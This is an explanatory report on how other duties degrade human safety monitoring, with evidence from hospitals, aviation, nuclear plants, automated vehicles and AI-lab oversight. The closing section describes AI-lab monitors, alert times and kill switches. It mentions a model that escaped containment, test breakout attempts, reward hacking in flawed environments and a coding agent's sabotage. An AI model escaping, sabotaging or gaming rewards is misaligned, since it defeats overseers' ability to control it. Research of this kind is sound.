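Other work usually makes a monitor slower to notice a failure or more likely to miss it, but the effect in experiments ranges from severe to undetectable. It depends largely on whether an alert signals the failure and how long the monitor looks away for each piece of work. Monitors with no other work also miss many failures, so removing every side task would not guarantee good monitoring.

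### Other work and steady automation

The best-known evidence comes from a flight simulation on a personal computer. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with 40 people in all. In one, people kept a moving target centred and managed the aircraft's fuel by hand while software monitored the gauges and corrected malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions the software missed.

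*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Twenty-four adults took part. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block, and participants had ten seconds to correct each one that the software missed. For some participants, the software caught the same share in every block (14 of 16 for half of them, 9 of 16 for the rest). For the others, it alternated between those two rates every ten minutes.

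People with alternating software were soon catching more than 80 percent of the failures left to them. Those with steady software caught far fewer, and the gap was statistically significant in every block after the first. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off. Those who had used steady software improved but still did worse than the others.

It made no significant difference whether the steady software caught 14 malfunctions or 9. People seem to have relaxed because the software was consistent, even when it missed nearly half of the malfunctions.

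In the 1993 paper's other condition, people had only the gauges to watch, and they detected failures very efficiently however steady the software was. The joystick and fuel pumps can't fully explain the misses, because people with alternating software had the same manual work and did well. The misses came from combining other work with steady automation. Safety roles that have drifted usually combine the two, since a mature system tends to perform much the same from one day to the next.

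*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the research that followed and concluded that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not overcome it.

The experiment was harsher than many real jobs in one way, because the researchers told people to focus on the two manual tasks, which were continuous, while also supervising the software. A reviewer whose manager counts closed cases is in a similar position, but a technician who occasionally answers the phone and knows that the screens come first is probably better off. The experiment was easier than real work in another way, because the software missed something at least twice every ten minutes, while a monitor at work may wait months for a miss.

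The 1992 report also describes an experiment in which people did all three tasks by hand before software took over one of them for ten minutes. When it took over the steering or the fuel, they responded faster to the gauges. Their accuracy also rose, but the increase fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The groups were small, and both benefits generally shrank as people practised, so practice may reduce how much a side task interferes with monitoring, even if it doesn't eliminate complacency.

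### What happens at the heart monitors

*Patient load effects on response time to critical arrhythmias in cardiac telemetry* (Segall et al., 2015) reports a more realistic trial, in which 42 hospital technicians and cardiac nurses watched simulated heart monitors for four hours. Each person monitored 16, 24, 32, 40 or 48 patients while also documenting events and phoning in reports, as they would at work. At some point, one patient went into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic heart rhythm that kills within minutes if untreated.

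People took longer to report a problem when they were watching more patients. The group watching 48 patients missed the 20-second response goal significantly more often than any group watching fewer. Each group had only about eight people, so the trial is better evidence that responses slow as the number of patients rises than of how many patients one person can safely watch.

The extra work in this trial was more monitoring and the related paperwork, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of ordering supplies or setting up charts. It does suggest that a technician with thirty patients has less spare capacity than she appears to. On real wards, Segall, Joines and Baldwin (2022) staged simulated arrhythmias and found that nurses responded more slowly when they felt their workload was higher, and that experience made no difference. They acknowledged that they could not fully separate the effect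 of workload from everything else happening on the ward.

Clerical work is fairly common among monitor watchers, the hospital staff who watch patients' heart monitors and alert the nurses. In an online survey of 413 American hospital staff, published in 2016, 61 percent said their hospital used monitor watchers. Among those asked about the watchers' duties, 22 percent said the watchers also worked as unit clerks. About 40 percent said watchers wrote in medical records, and a similar share said they changed the batteries in portable equipment. Watchers were responsible for 29 patients on average, and most worked 12-hour shifts, three times as long as a session in the 2015 trial.

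Almost all the respondents were nurses recruited through professional associations, so these figures are shares of nurses who chose to answer, not of hospitals. The survey also doesn't show whether the clerical duties were added over time or were part of the job from the start. Veeva's trial registration, *Effect of monitoring system design on response time to cardiac arrhythmias*, reports that hospitals differ in the additional tasks they assign to watchers, and that the number of patients per watcher ranges from 16 to 72.

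Few hospitals seem to know what difference their watchers make. Among survey respondents who knew whether their hospital had analysed this, three quarters said it never had.

Relias Media's *Are Dedicated Monitor Watchers Necessary?* describes a test in which a 26-bed cardiac unit at a university hospital spent nine months with a nurse assigned to watch the screens and nine months without one, treating about 1,200 patients in each period. The rates of most of the harms the researchers measured were no lower with the dedicated watcher.

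This finding counts against the assumption that a monitor free of other duties saves lives, though there are possible explanations. Serious events may be too rare for a study of 2,400 patients to detect a moderate benefit, and nurses on a small unit can often hear the alarms themselves. The two periods may also have differed in other ways. Still, the study compared outcomes for real patients, which the laboratory trials can't do, and found little benefit.

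### Supervising several vehicles or AI agents

Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance*, found that a side task barely impaired remote operators. They asked 34 people with technical degrees to help automated vehicles from a remote workstation. In one scenario, a vehicle had stopped because it mistook a puddle for an obstacle, and the operator had to check the cameras and clear the vehicle to continue. In some trials, the operators also listened to a stream of digits and said whether each one matched the digit before it or, in a harder version, the digit two places back.

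Operators accepted a request after about 7 seconds without the memory task and about 6 seconds with it, but the difference was not significant. They took about 47 seconds to resolve a request during the harder version of the memory task and 41 during the easier one. The trials without a memory task always came first, so practice may have hidden some of the slowdown from the task.

The task also left their eyes free, and every request appeared as a notification on the screen, so nobody had to notice a problem without being alerted. Side tasks may well do little harm when a system reliably reports its own problems, but companies employ monitors largely because systems don't always do so.

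The same distinction helps reconcile two claims about fleets. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), which compared ways to guide automated vehicles past road works, found that remote operators could handle several requests in parallel, within limits, and were more satisfied handling two than one. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) cites an argument that one person can't support a vehicle while overseeing a whole fleet, because building an understanding of each situation takes too much attention. An operator can work through a short queue of requests, but while she does so she isn't looking for a vehicle that has a problem and hasn't asked for help.

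Programmers who supervise AI coding agents often assign themselves extra work. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 people in a research organisation who regularly run several agents at once, most commonly three. They usually started another agent because they had to wait for the first. A charge nurse uses the same reasoning when handing the phone to a technician who seems to have time, but here the monitor and the manager are the same person. The programmers then missed agents that had stalled or needed an answer, and lost track of which agent was doing what.

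Long and colleagues built a dashboard for supervising agents and tested it with 16 developers. Developers using it completed tasks at a 63 percent higher rate, supervised about one more agent at peak, and said keeping track took less effort. But they did not report feeling significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent.

Notifications don't solve the problem if people have stopped reading them. Long and colleagues cite an experiment in which 94 percent of more than 100 developers failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. Even with an explicit warning, 56 percent accepted the malicious code.

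Better signals can still help. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had people watch automated ground and aerial vehicles for hazards. Signals they could feel, with or without visual ones, made them more aware of the situation than visual signals alone, without adding to their workload.

### How long is each look away?

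A simple calculation shows why the length of a task matters as well as the total amount of work. Suppose a monitor looks away *n* times an hour, for *g* seconds each time, and can tolerate a delay of *s* seconds before it is too late to start responding. If a failure begins near the end of a look away, she will turn back in time. She will be too late only if it begins in the first *g* − *s* seconds. When *g* is greater than *s*, the chance of missing a failure that begins at a random moment is therefore

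*n*(*g* − *s*) / 3600

If *s* is 2 seconds, the lower end of what investigators allowed an attentive driver in the Tempe crash, a monitor who looks away thirty times for 4 seconds each has a 1.7 percent chance of missing the failure. A monitor who looks away sixty times for 10 seconds each has a 13 percent chance. The second monitor looks away for five times as long in total but is eight times as likely to miss the failure.

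The effect of length is clearer if the total stays the same. Each monitor in this table looks away for ten minutes of every hour:

| Looks away per hour | Length of each | Chance of a miss if 2 seconds' delay is tolerable | Chance of a miss if 20 seconds' delay is tolerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2 seconds | 0% | 0% |
| 150 | 4 seconds | 8.3% | 0% |
| 60 | 10 seconds | 13.3% | 0% |
| 20 | 30 seconds | 15.6% | 5.6% |
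| 10 | 60 seconds | 16.1% | 11.1% |

Breaking a task into shorter pieces helps a lot only if the pieces are about as short as the tolerable delay. If a monitor in a car has 2 seconds to react, splitting a one-minute report into 30-second pieces barely reduces the risk. If the monitor has 20 seconds, the same split halves the risk, and a 10-second task adds none. A side task that is reasonable in one safety role may therefore be reckless in another.

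The formula depends on several assumptions:

- Failures are equally likely at any moment, whatever the monitor is doing. A good monitor looks away when little is happening, which lowers the risk. A tablet that asks for input just after a takeover probably raises it.
- No alarm calls her back.
- She understands the scene the instant she looks back. If that takes her a second, each look away is in effect a second longer, and the risk in the first example rises from 1.7 to 2.5 percent.
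- She catches everything while she is looking.

The last assumption is the least realistic. A technician on the phone may look at the screens but take in very little, and the formula counts that as watching.

### Slower losses

Some effects of other work, such as fading skill, would not show up in an experiment that lasts an afternoon. Skill matters when a failure is subtle and hard to judge. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people use a coding agent that sometimes produced a hidden defect. Beginners found and fixed 17 percent of the defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no difference, so it was not a substitute for knowing how to program.

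There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact percentages are unreliable. In separate interviews with 12 regular users of AI, one said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI now wrote everything. This is only one person's impression, but losing skills this way could plausibly make someone worse at checking work they could once have done.

A monitor can also lose track of what the system is doing. The programmers whom Long and colleagues interviewed struggled to recover the context of a session after an interruption. Similarly, a ward technician who has been on the phone may see that a patient's heart rate is 50 and not know whether it has been 50 all evening or was 80 ten minutes ago. The formula assumes that she recovers fully once she looks back, but she may need much longer to reconstruct the history she needs to interpret the number.

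Finally, a monitor may become reluctant to stop work that she is also paid to keep moving. Someone supervising an AI agent usually wants its output too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that such users have to play several roles at once, while developers mostly judge agents by speed, accuracy and throughput. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed admitted to checking less when in a rush, even if the result was worse.

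There is less evidence for this reluctance than for missed signals. The economic model of rewarded tasks predicts that people paid for output will stop the system less often than people paid only to watch, and the interviews fit that prediction, but none of these experiments compared the two groups.

### A monitor with nothing else to do

One argument for giving monitors side tasks is that idle monitors perform poorly, and a good deal of evidence supports this. In Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, volunteers watched a pointer move round a dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Researchers have since found the same decline, known as the vigilance decrement, in people watching for network intrusions, running partly automated trains and controlling industrial processes.

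In the 1993 experiment, people who had only the gauges to watch monitored them almost perfectly, but their sessions lasted 30 minutes and failures came often. That result is less reassuring for night shifts, which are longer and have less frequent failures. AHRQ PSNet warns that viewing many heart monitors at once may have a "mesmerizing effect" that leaves the watcher tired and less vigilant.

Psychologists disagree about how much boredom contributes to the vigilance decrement. According to *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019), Peter Hancock attributes the decrement to typical laboratory displays, which bore people and take away their sense of control in ways that real workplaces may not. Joel Warm and his colleagues argued that automation makes the decrement more likely, however good the display is, because it turns operators into supervisors. If Hancock is right, employers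 can do a lot to keep monitors alert by making the work more interesting, but on Warm's view the nature of the job will always make that harder.

Participants in the coding experiment had no unrelated work to distract them, but they still fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases they got wrong. An obvious failure made them more alert only briefly. They caught half of the hidden defects that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct piece of work came in between. The latter figure comes from just six people.

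These participants were not purely monitors, since they also had to finish the code. They spent 62 percent of the time not typing on tasks where they caught the defect, compared with 43 percent on tasks where they missed it. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that they may have been reading or thinking during that time. A manager who saw them not typing might have concluded that they had time for other work.

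Studies of drone operators offer more direct support for allowing a little distraction. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013), people supervised several simulated vehicles for four hours, with something to do only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Over the session, they generally became less able to keep their attention on the task but responded faster, though this may simply be because they were learning the system.

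In this line of research at MIT, one participant was distracted about 45 percent of the time but did nearly as well as the top performer, who was distracted about 10 percent of the time. The more distracted participant kept switching back to the vehicles in a regular cycle. This is only one person, and people in these studies chose their own distractions and could drop them whenever they liked, which someone with a caller on the line can't do as easily.

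People also differ in how much help they need. Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues (2012), in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, gave each participant one four-hour session with alerts and one without. The alerts seemed to help people who were distracted much of the time, but perhaps not those who could keep concentrating. Ricciardi reports in *Boredom makes me nervous* that a 2016 review of the field, *Boredom in the Workplace*, stressed that people need to find other activities to stay alert during dull work.

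Driving researchers have found something similar. In *Potential Benefits and Costs of Concurrent Task Engagement to Maintain Vigilance* (Atchley and Chan, 2011), people drove a long, monotonous route in a simulator, and those given a word task late in the drive kept to their lane better than those given none. *The Interaction Between Highly Automated Driving and the Development of Drowsiness* (Schömig et al., 2015) found that a quiz helped keep people awake while a simulated car drove itself. But staying awake or in lane is easier than noticing a rare failure, and a spoken task, unlike a chart or a tablet, lets people keep their eyes on the road.

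Extending the formula for missed failures shows when a side task would help a monitor catch more of them. Suppose a bored monitor with no side task catches 80 percent of failures, and a side task makes her alert enough to catch 85 percent of those she is in time for. Both figures are invented. If the task takes thirty 4-second looks away an hour, she catches about 84 percent of all failures. If it takes sixty 10-second looks, she catches only 74 percent, and she would have to catch 92 percent of the failures she is in time for to do as well as she did without the task. A task that keeps someone alert can therefore still do more harm than good if it takes too long.

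### Which tasks may help?

The side tasks most likely to help are brief, easy to interrupt and about the system the monitor is watching. Calling out each pedestrian to a colleague, as Uber's two-person crews ideally did, meets all three conditions because it takes a second, the operator can stop mid-word, and it is almost part of monitoring.

A task can meet the conditions and still be useless if people can do it without thinking. Many trains have a pedal or button that drivers must press periodically to show they are awake. According to *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026), drivers can learn to respond so automatically that they operate the device correctly even when they have become less vigilant and less aware of the situation. People who approve an AI agent's steps one by one can develop a similar habit, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls "approval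 fatigue". To be useful, a task probably has to make people report something that changes, such as the trend in the heart rate on screen 12 over the past ten minutes.

The case for keeping other tasks short is reasonably firm where a failure leaves only seconds to respond, because it rests mostly on arithmetic. The case for making them interruptible is weaker, since it relies on common sense and on the drone studies, in which people could turn back to the vehicles whenever they chose. The case for making them relevant to the monitored system is weaker still. None of these studies gave monitors relevant and irrelevant tasks of the same length and compared how many rare failures they caught over weeks of ordinary shifts.

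Most of the side tasks in the real cases still distract from monitoring. Answering a ward's phone can be brief, but the caller decides when the call starts and often when it ends. Charting can wait, but the technician has to look at a different patient's paperwork. Uber's tagging was quick and concerned the car, but the operator had to think about an event that was already over.

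## Which rules keep safety posts free of other work?

In most jobs, an employer may give a safety monitor any other work. A few rules prevent this, but the strictest apply only in narrow situations, such as when an airliner is close to the ground or a nuclear plant is moving fuel. Newer rules for automated cars and AI mostly require the person to have training and authority, and let the employer decide what else the job includes.

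### Pilots close to the ground

In September 1974, an Eastern Air Lines jet crashed while approaching Charlotte, North Carolina, and 72 people died. The pilots had been chatting about politics and used cars during the descent. Other crews told NASA's confidential reporting system that routine company duties, such as announcements to passengers, had distracted them. According to *Issue Number 4* of ASRS Directline, a newsletter from that system, a 1979 study of distraction led to what pilots call the sterile cockpit rule. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted it in 1981.

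The rule in eCFR's *Flight crewmember duties* (1981) covers taxiing, take-off, landing and all other flight below 10,000 feet except cruising. During these phases, an airline may not require, and a pilot may not perform, any duty that isn't needed to operate the aircraft safely. Forbidden duties include ordering galley supplies, confirming passengers' connections, pointing out sights and filling in payroll records. A separate paragraph forbids the captain to permit things pilots choose to do, such as eating or idle conversation.

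The ban on company duties helps prevent role drift because it binds the employer. If an airline asks a pilot to call ahead about catering, the pilot can refuse and cite the law. A hospital technician usually has nothing similar to cite when the charge nurse asks them to answer the phone.

The FAA can fine an airline or suspend a pilot's licence, but it seldom sees a breach. Investigators listen to the cockpit voice recorder after an accident, and pilots are likely to behave well when an examiner is aboard. Most information about breaches on ordinary flights comes from pilots who report their own.

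Robert Sumwalt, who later chaired the NTSB, reviewed 63 such reports for ASRS Directline's *The Sterile Cockpit*. The aircraft had strayed from its altitude in 48 percent of them and from its course in 14 percent, and another 14 percent involved errors on runways. Sumwalt thought most crews had broken the rule without meaning to. According to General Aviation News (2018), close to 500 pilots had reported violations. It also described a Continental Airlines jet that landed in Houston with its wheels up in 1996, after the crew had been discussing the captain's tennis game.

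These reports show that the rule did not end distraction, but they can't show how often crews break it, because nobody knows how many breaches go unreported. The NASA newsletter credited the rule with reducing hazards from distraction, which is plausible, but the number of voluntary reports also depends on how willing pilots are to send them.

The rule originally left pilots free to do other work at cruising altitude. In October 2009, two Northwest Airlines pilots flew more than 100 miles past Minneapolis while working through the company's new crew scheduling system on their laptops. Congress responded by banning pilots from using personal phones and laptops at the controls throughout a flight, and the FAA added the ban to the rule in 2014. The ban exempts "employment-related" communications under FAA-approved procedures, so an airline could still have pilots handle some company messages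 while cruising, much as Rafaela Vasquez's lawyers said Uber did with its test drivers.

A strict rule can also stop people from passing on useful information. Cabin crew sometimes hesitate to tell the pilots about a technical problem during a protected phase, so their training has to cover what they should report anyway, such as signs of a de-icing problem or a suspicious bag.

The sterile cockpit rule works as well as it does because pilots know in advance when the risk is highest. A technician watching heart monitors doesn't know when a patient's heart will stop, and a test driver can't predict when the software will miss a pedestrian. Giving them the same protection would mean keeping their whole shift free of other work, which would cost an employer far more than doing so for a few minutes at each end of a flight.

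### Reactor operators and ships' lookouts

Nuclear plants also have a period of known risk, when staff load fuel or otherwise alter the reactor core. A senior operator must directly supervise this work, and under the NRC's *Conditions of licenses* the plant "shall not assign other duties to this person". The ban has no exception for small or harmless duties, so any other assignment an inspector finds is a breach.

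The NRC kept this ban in its 2026 licensing rules for new types of reactor, as eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* shows. It exempted refuelling at plants that can refuel while running, presumably because the work is more routine there. Apart from the ban, the rules require each plant to follow an NRC-approved staffing plan, so how well they protect a post will depend on what the plan contains. The NRC's decision to keep the ban is notable because its chairman, proposing a separate set of reforms that July, promised to "strip out rigid frameworks", according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

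When a reactor is running normally, the main requirement is presence. A licensed operator must be at the controls at all times, and a senior operator must be in the control room. The NRC's *Guidance on Being Operator at the Controls of a Nuclear Power Plant* (1976) explained how a plant could meet the requirement:

- The operator should "give his attention to the condition of the plant at all times".
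- The plant should mark out, preferably on a sketch, the area where the operator must stay.
- The operator should not leave that area for any non-emergency reason, even to confer with a colleague, until a qualified replacement has taken over.
- The replacement should first get a briefing on the state of the plant.
- Nobody should be the operator at the controls for two reactors at once.

Most of this is easy to check. The NRC keeps inspectors at every operating plant, and they can compare the sketch with where the operator is standing. It is harder for them to tell what the operator is paying attention to. The guide counts data logging among the operator's responsibilities, so an operator could spend much of a shift on records without leaving the marked area. The guide is also not binding, and a plant may propose another way to meet the requirement. The NRC issued the latest version in 2008,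 and it also covers senior operators in the control room.

A rule that requires operators to be at their posts does not guarantee that they pay attention. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping and playing video games while at their required posts.

The NRC's minimum staffing numbers don't specify who does what in an emergency. In *Staffing of Fire Brigade* (1981), Hanauer, who ran the NRC's human factors division, concluded that only two people in a typical six-person crew at a one-reactor plant could join the fire brigade. A regulation expressly barred the shift supervisor. The control room operator had to stay at the panel, the safety adviser had to be free to advise, and one of the two auxiliary operators had to be available to carry out instructions from the control room.

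Shifts were due to grow to at least ten people by July 1982, which by Hanauer's method would leave six for the brigade. One of the six was the communicator, who would also have to telephone the authorities during a fire. Even a careful count can miss such a conflict if it treats everyone without duties at the control panel as free.

Hanauer wanted to keep four people out of the fire brigade, but the regulations excluded only the shift supervisor by name. That difference mattered a decade later, when Vermont Yankee defended making its safety adviser the fire brigade leader.

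A nonbinding warning can still have some effect. According to the NRC's *Issue 175*, 93 percent of the licensees that answered an industry survey said they had reviewed their staffing after the NRC's 1991 notice about overstretched shifts. The figure is self-reported, and a review doesn't guarantee that anything changed.

The international rule on ships' lookouts is worded as firmly as the NRC's refuelling ban. Under the STCW Code, the International Maritime Organization's standards for training and watchkeeping, "no other duties shall be undertaken or assigned which could interfere" with keeping a lookout. The country where a ship is registered enforces this, and inspectors in foreign ports can examine the ship's records. But no outside inspector is on the bridge at night. The *BBC Marmara*'s logbook listed a lookout who was reportedly not on the bridge, so an inspector reading it in port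 would have found no violation.

### The shift supervisor's paperwork

After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC also tried to remove duties that had already been added to a safety post. Shift supervisors were responsible for running the plant safely, but they also had much administrative work. The NRC required each company to have the senior officer responsible for plant operations review the supervisor's administrative duties, and to delegate any that detracted from the supervisor's responsibility for safety. It later included this requirement in NUREG-0737, its 1980 list of post-accident actions.

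This rule comes closest to remedying role drift. It required someone senior enough to remove the small duties to review them all together. The delegated work also had to go to operations staff who were not on duty in the control room, so a company couldn't pass it to another operator there. Hanauer's memo mentions that the new communicator on each shift could help the supervisor with administration.

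The NRC (1979) gave plants 30 days to commit in writing to its first set of post-accident requirements. Its reviewers later had "shift supervisor administrative duties" on their list of written procedures, so they could at least check that a procedure existed. They still had to judge whether a particular form detracted from safety. A single review also goes out of date. If a supervisor gains one small duty every few months, a company that reviewed the post in 1980 could have had a supervisor with as many extra duties as before by 1985, even with its procedure still in place.

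### When the other job is a conflict of interest

A company can undermine a safety role by giving the person who holds it a second job that they would have to check, even if they still have plenty of time for the safety role. Uber's self-driving division did this when its head of operations also acted as safety manager. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) addresses a similar problem. It requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who advises them on privacy law and monitors whether they follow it. Article 38(6) allows the officer to have other tasks, provided that those tasks do not create a conflict of interests.

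The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2023, in a case about X-FAB Dresden, a German chipmaker that had dismissed its data protection officer, who also chaired the employees' works council. The court ruled that a conflict may exist if the other role involves deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data, because the officer would then have to review those decisions independently. It left national courts to apply this test to each case. That June, Germany's Federal Labour Court decided that chairing a works council is typically incompatible with the officer's post.

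National data protection authorities enforce the rule, and they can often spot a breach from an organisation chart. In 2020 the Belgian authority fined a company €50,000 because its data protection officer also headed compliance, risk management and audit. Two years later the Berlin authority announced a €525,000 fine for a company whose officer also managed two firms that processed data for the company. The authority had already warned the company.

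By the same test, Uber's head of operations would have failed as an independent safety manager, since he decided how the cars ran. A hospital technician who answers the phone would pass, because answering calls doesn't require her to check her own decisions. The rule on conflicts therefore does little to limit ordinary side tasks. The GDPR separately requires employers to give the data protection officer the necessary resources, and guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities recommend setting a percentage of working time for the role if it is part-time. That percentage would be easy to check against a timesheet, but the GDPR doesn't require employers to set one.

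The US Department of Justice deals with compliance staff less directly. Its *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* lists questions for prosecutors deciding how to treat a company under investigation, including whether compliance staff have "other, non-compliance responsibilities". A bad answer is not itself a breach, but it could contribute to a harsher outcome. The question is broader than the GDPR's rule because it covers ordinary extra work as well as conflicts of interest. However, prosecutors normally ask it only after something has gone wrong.

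### Test drivers and remote staff

Rules for automated cars cover a test driver's abilities more fully than the rest of the job. California's regulations for testing with a person at the wheel have required the driver either to control the car or to be "actively monitoring" it, ready to take over immediately. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles can suspend a company's testing permit.

This wording doesn't settle whether a driver may tag events on a tablet. A company could argue that its driver monitors actively between taps, and the regulator would need video from inside the car to disprove that. California has had companies report collisions and when drivers took over from the software. Those reports help show how well the cars perform, but they are a poor guide to what drivers were doing on trips with no collision or takeover.

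The rules California adopted in 2018 for testing driverless cars went further in combining duties. They defined a remote operator as someone who monitors the car and can also talk to the people in it. This is reasonable because a passenger in a driverless car may need help in an emergency. But the definition put no limit on ordinary customer service, so a monitor could spend much of the day answering riders' questions. In 2025 the state proposed updated rules with new requirements for remote staff.

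Two voluntary guides cover test drivers in more detail: J3018 from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and PAS 1884 from the British Standards Institution. Any advice in them about workload or other duties binds a company only if a permit, a contract or the company's own procedures adopt it. A court might also use the guides to judge whether a company took reasonable care, but only after a crash.

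### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the company that develops a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Article 14 requires the developer to build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need.

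Neither article limits what else these people do. Suppose a bank trains an employee to oversee its credit-scoring system, gives her the power to overrule it, and then has her answer customers' calls for most of the day. She has the competence, training and authority that Article 26 requires. A regulator could argue that the "support" it also requires includes enough time, and that oversight done between calls isn't effective. That seems reasonable, but the bank could reply that Article 26 also preserves its freedom to organise its own resources.

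The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The system's logs must identify those people, so an auditor can see if the same person confirmed hundreds of matches in an hour. For other high-risk systems, an organisation must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, but the logs may contain nothing about what the overseer was doing.

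National authorities will enforce these duties, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Until then, there will be no enforcement record of how authorities interpret "support".

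### What makes a rule checkable

An inspector can check a rule much more easily if it depends on facts that two people would agree about, such as whether an aircraft was below 10,000 feet or whether a plant gave its refuelling supervisor another job. It is much harder to establish whether a driver was "actively monitoring", even with video. Naming forbidden tasks also makes a rule easier to check, because nobody has to prove that ordering galley supplies distracted a pilot on a particular flight.

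Someone also has to be able to detect violations of the rule. Suppose a hospital bans its heart-monitor technicians from doing clerical work, but one of them still spends 20 percent of her shift on it. One unannounced visit at a random time has a 20 percent chance of catching her doing it. Ten independent visits at random times have an 89 percent chance of catching her at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If the clerical work takes only 2 percent of her shift, ten visits have an 18 percent chance, so inspections alone would probably miss it.

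Records would be a better way to enforce a ban on side tasks, because these tasks produce countable results, which is also why they appeal to managers. A hospital ward's phone log and the names on its charts, for example, would show even a small amount of clerical work. Records are most trustworthy when people create them for a purpose other than proving compliance. A lookout's entry in a ship's log exists largely for that purpose, so a crew that breaks the rule has a reason to falsify it.

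If a rule applies only to the monitor, her employer can assign extra work and then blame her for doing it. The sterile cockpit rule covers both the airline and the pilot, so an investigator can ask who asked for the task as well as who did it.

A rule can meet all of these conditions without ensuring that the person in the post is paying attention. The Peach Bottom operators were in the right room but inattentive, and a technician with no clerical work may still be daydreaming. Employers can also get around a ban on other duties by redefining the safety post to include them. For example, if the job description called an hourly checklist part of monitoring, the checklist would no longer count as other work.

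## Who oversees AI systems at AI companies, and what else do they do?

At the leading AI companies, software does most of the monitoring. People get involved when it raises an alert, when a model's past actions need investigating, or when a new model needs approval. Most AI oversight roles in late 2026 therefore resemble the job of the nuclear safety adviser, who waited elsewhere until called, more than that of the technician watching heart monitors. Many people in these roles seem to have other duties, and the senior staff who approve releases usually do. But nobody has publicly documented a case of role drift inside an AI laboratory.

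### Who answers the alarm?

OpenAI uses several stages to check its own AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers: probes that read signals from inside the model, an AI reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. A stage called "human response" comes only after these four.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the software pages the safety, security and research teams if it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary. They have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. This is a good default because it favors stopping the model when the team is unsure.

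OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of someone deciding to stop a job. OpenAI designed it to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if it fails itself. Kill switches can fail, as one did in a September 2026 incident, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

The 35 seconds are a small part of the total time. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity. If the alert and the decision each took the full half hour, a model could keep going for about an hour. OpenAI may be faster now.

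Anthropic's arrangement for tests of hacking ability relies less on a quick human response. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into suspicious and harmless. When the classifier detects an attempt to break out of the test, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. If the reviewer is busy with something else, the investigation will start late, but the model has already stopped. The same delay would matter more at OpenAI if the model kept running while staff decided what to do. Neither arrangement helps with a failure that the software doesn't detect.

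The people OpenAI pages, particularly the researchers, presumably spend most of their time on other work. For them, responding to alarms is a second duty by design. A researcher who knows the experiment can probably recognise a false alarm faster than anyone else, but may also lose days of work by pausing the experiment. OpenAI has not said whether it pages researchers about their own runs.

Like the on-call nuclear advisers, an engineer paged at night about an agent that has been working for hours has to learn what has happened before judging anything. OpenAI's automated investigators examine the full sequence of activity, so they could save the engineer time if their account of events is right.

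Customers make some of the decisions. When OpenAI's monitoring pauses a task in ChatGPT or its coding product Codex, the user may have to review the action before the task continues, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In software that connects to the model directly, the task stops without this option. A customer who reviews a paused task wanted it finished and may know little about why it was paused, so it seems unwise to count on that review to catch more than obvious mistakes.

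### Reviewers who fell behind

The best public account of overstretched reviewers is about training rather than live agents. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results. Each group of tasks, with its scoring, is called an "environment". A badly built environment lets the model earn rewards by cheating, and Anthropic has found that models trained in such environments can become willing to take potentially harmful actions to succeed at a task.

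Automated checks flag suspect environments. A person then reviews each flag and can keep the environment out of training. The reviewer doesn't have to decide within seconds, but a flawed environment keeps shaping the model until someone removes it.

By spring 2026 Anthropic was building training environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes for about a month and rebuilt the review process. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs. Even so, reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, so some flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic said it was tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

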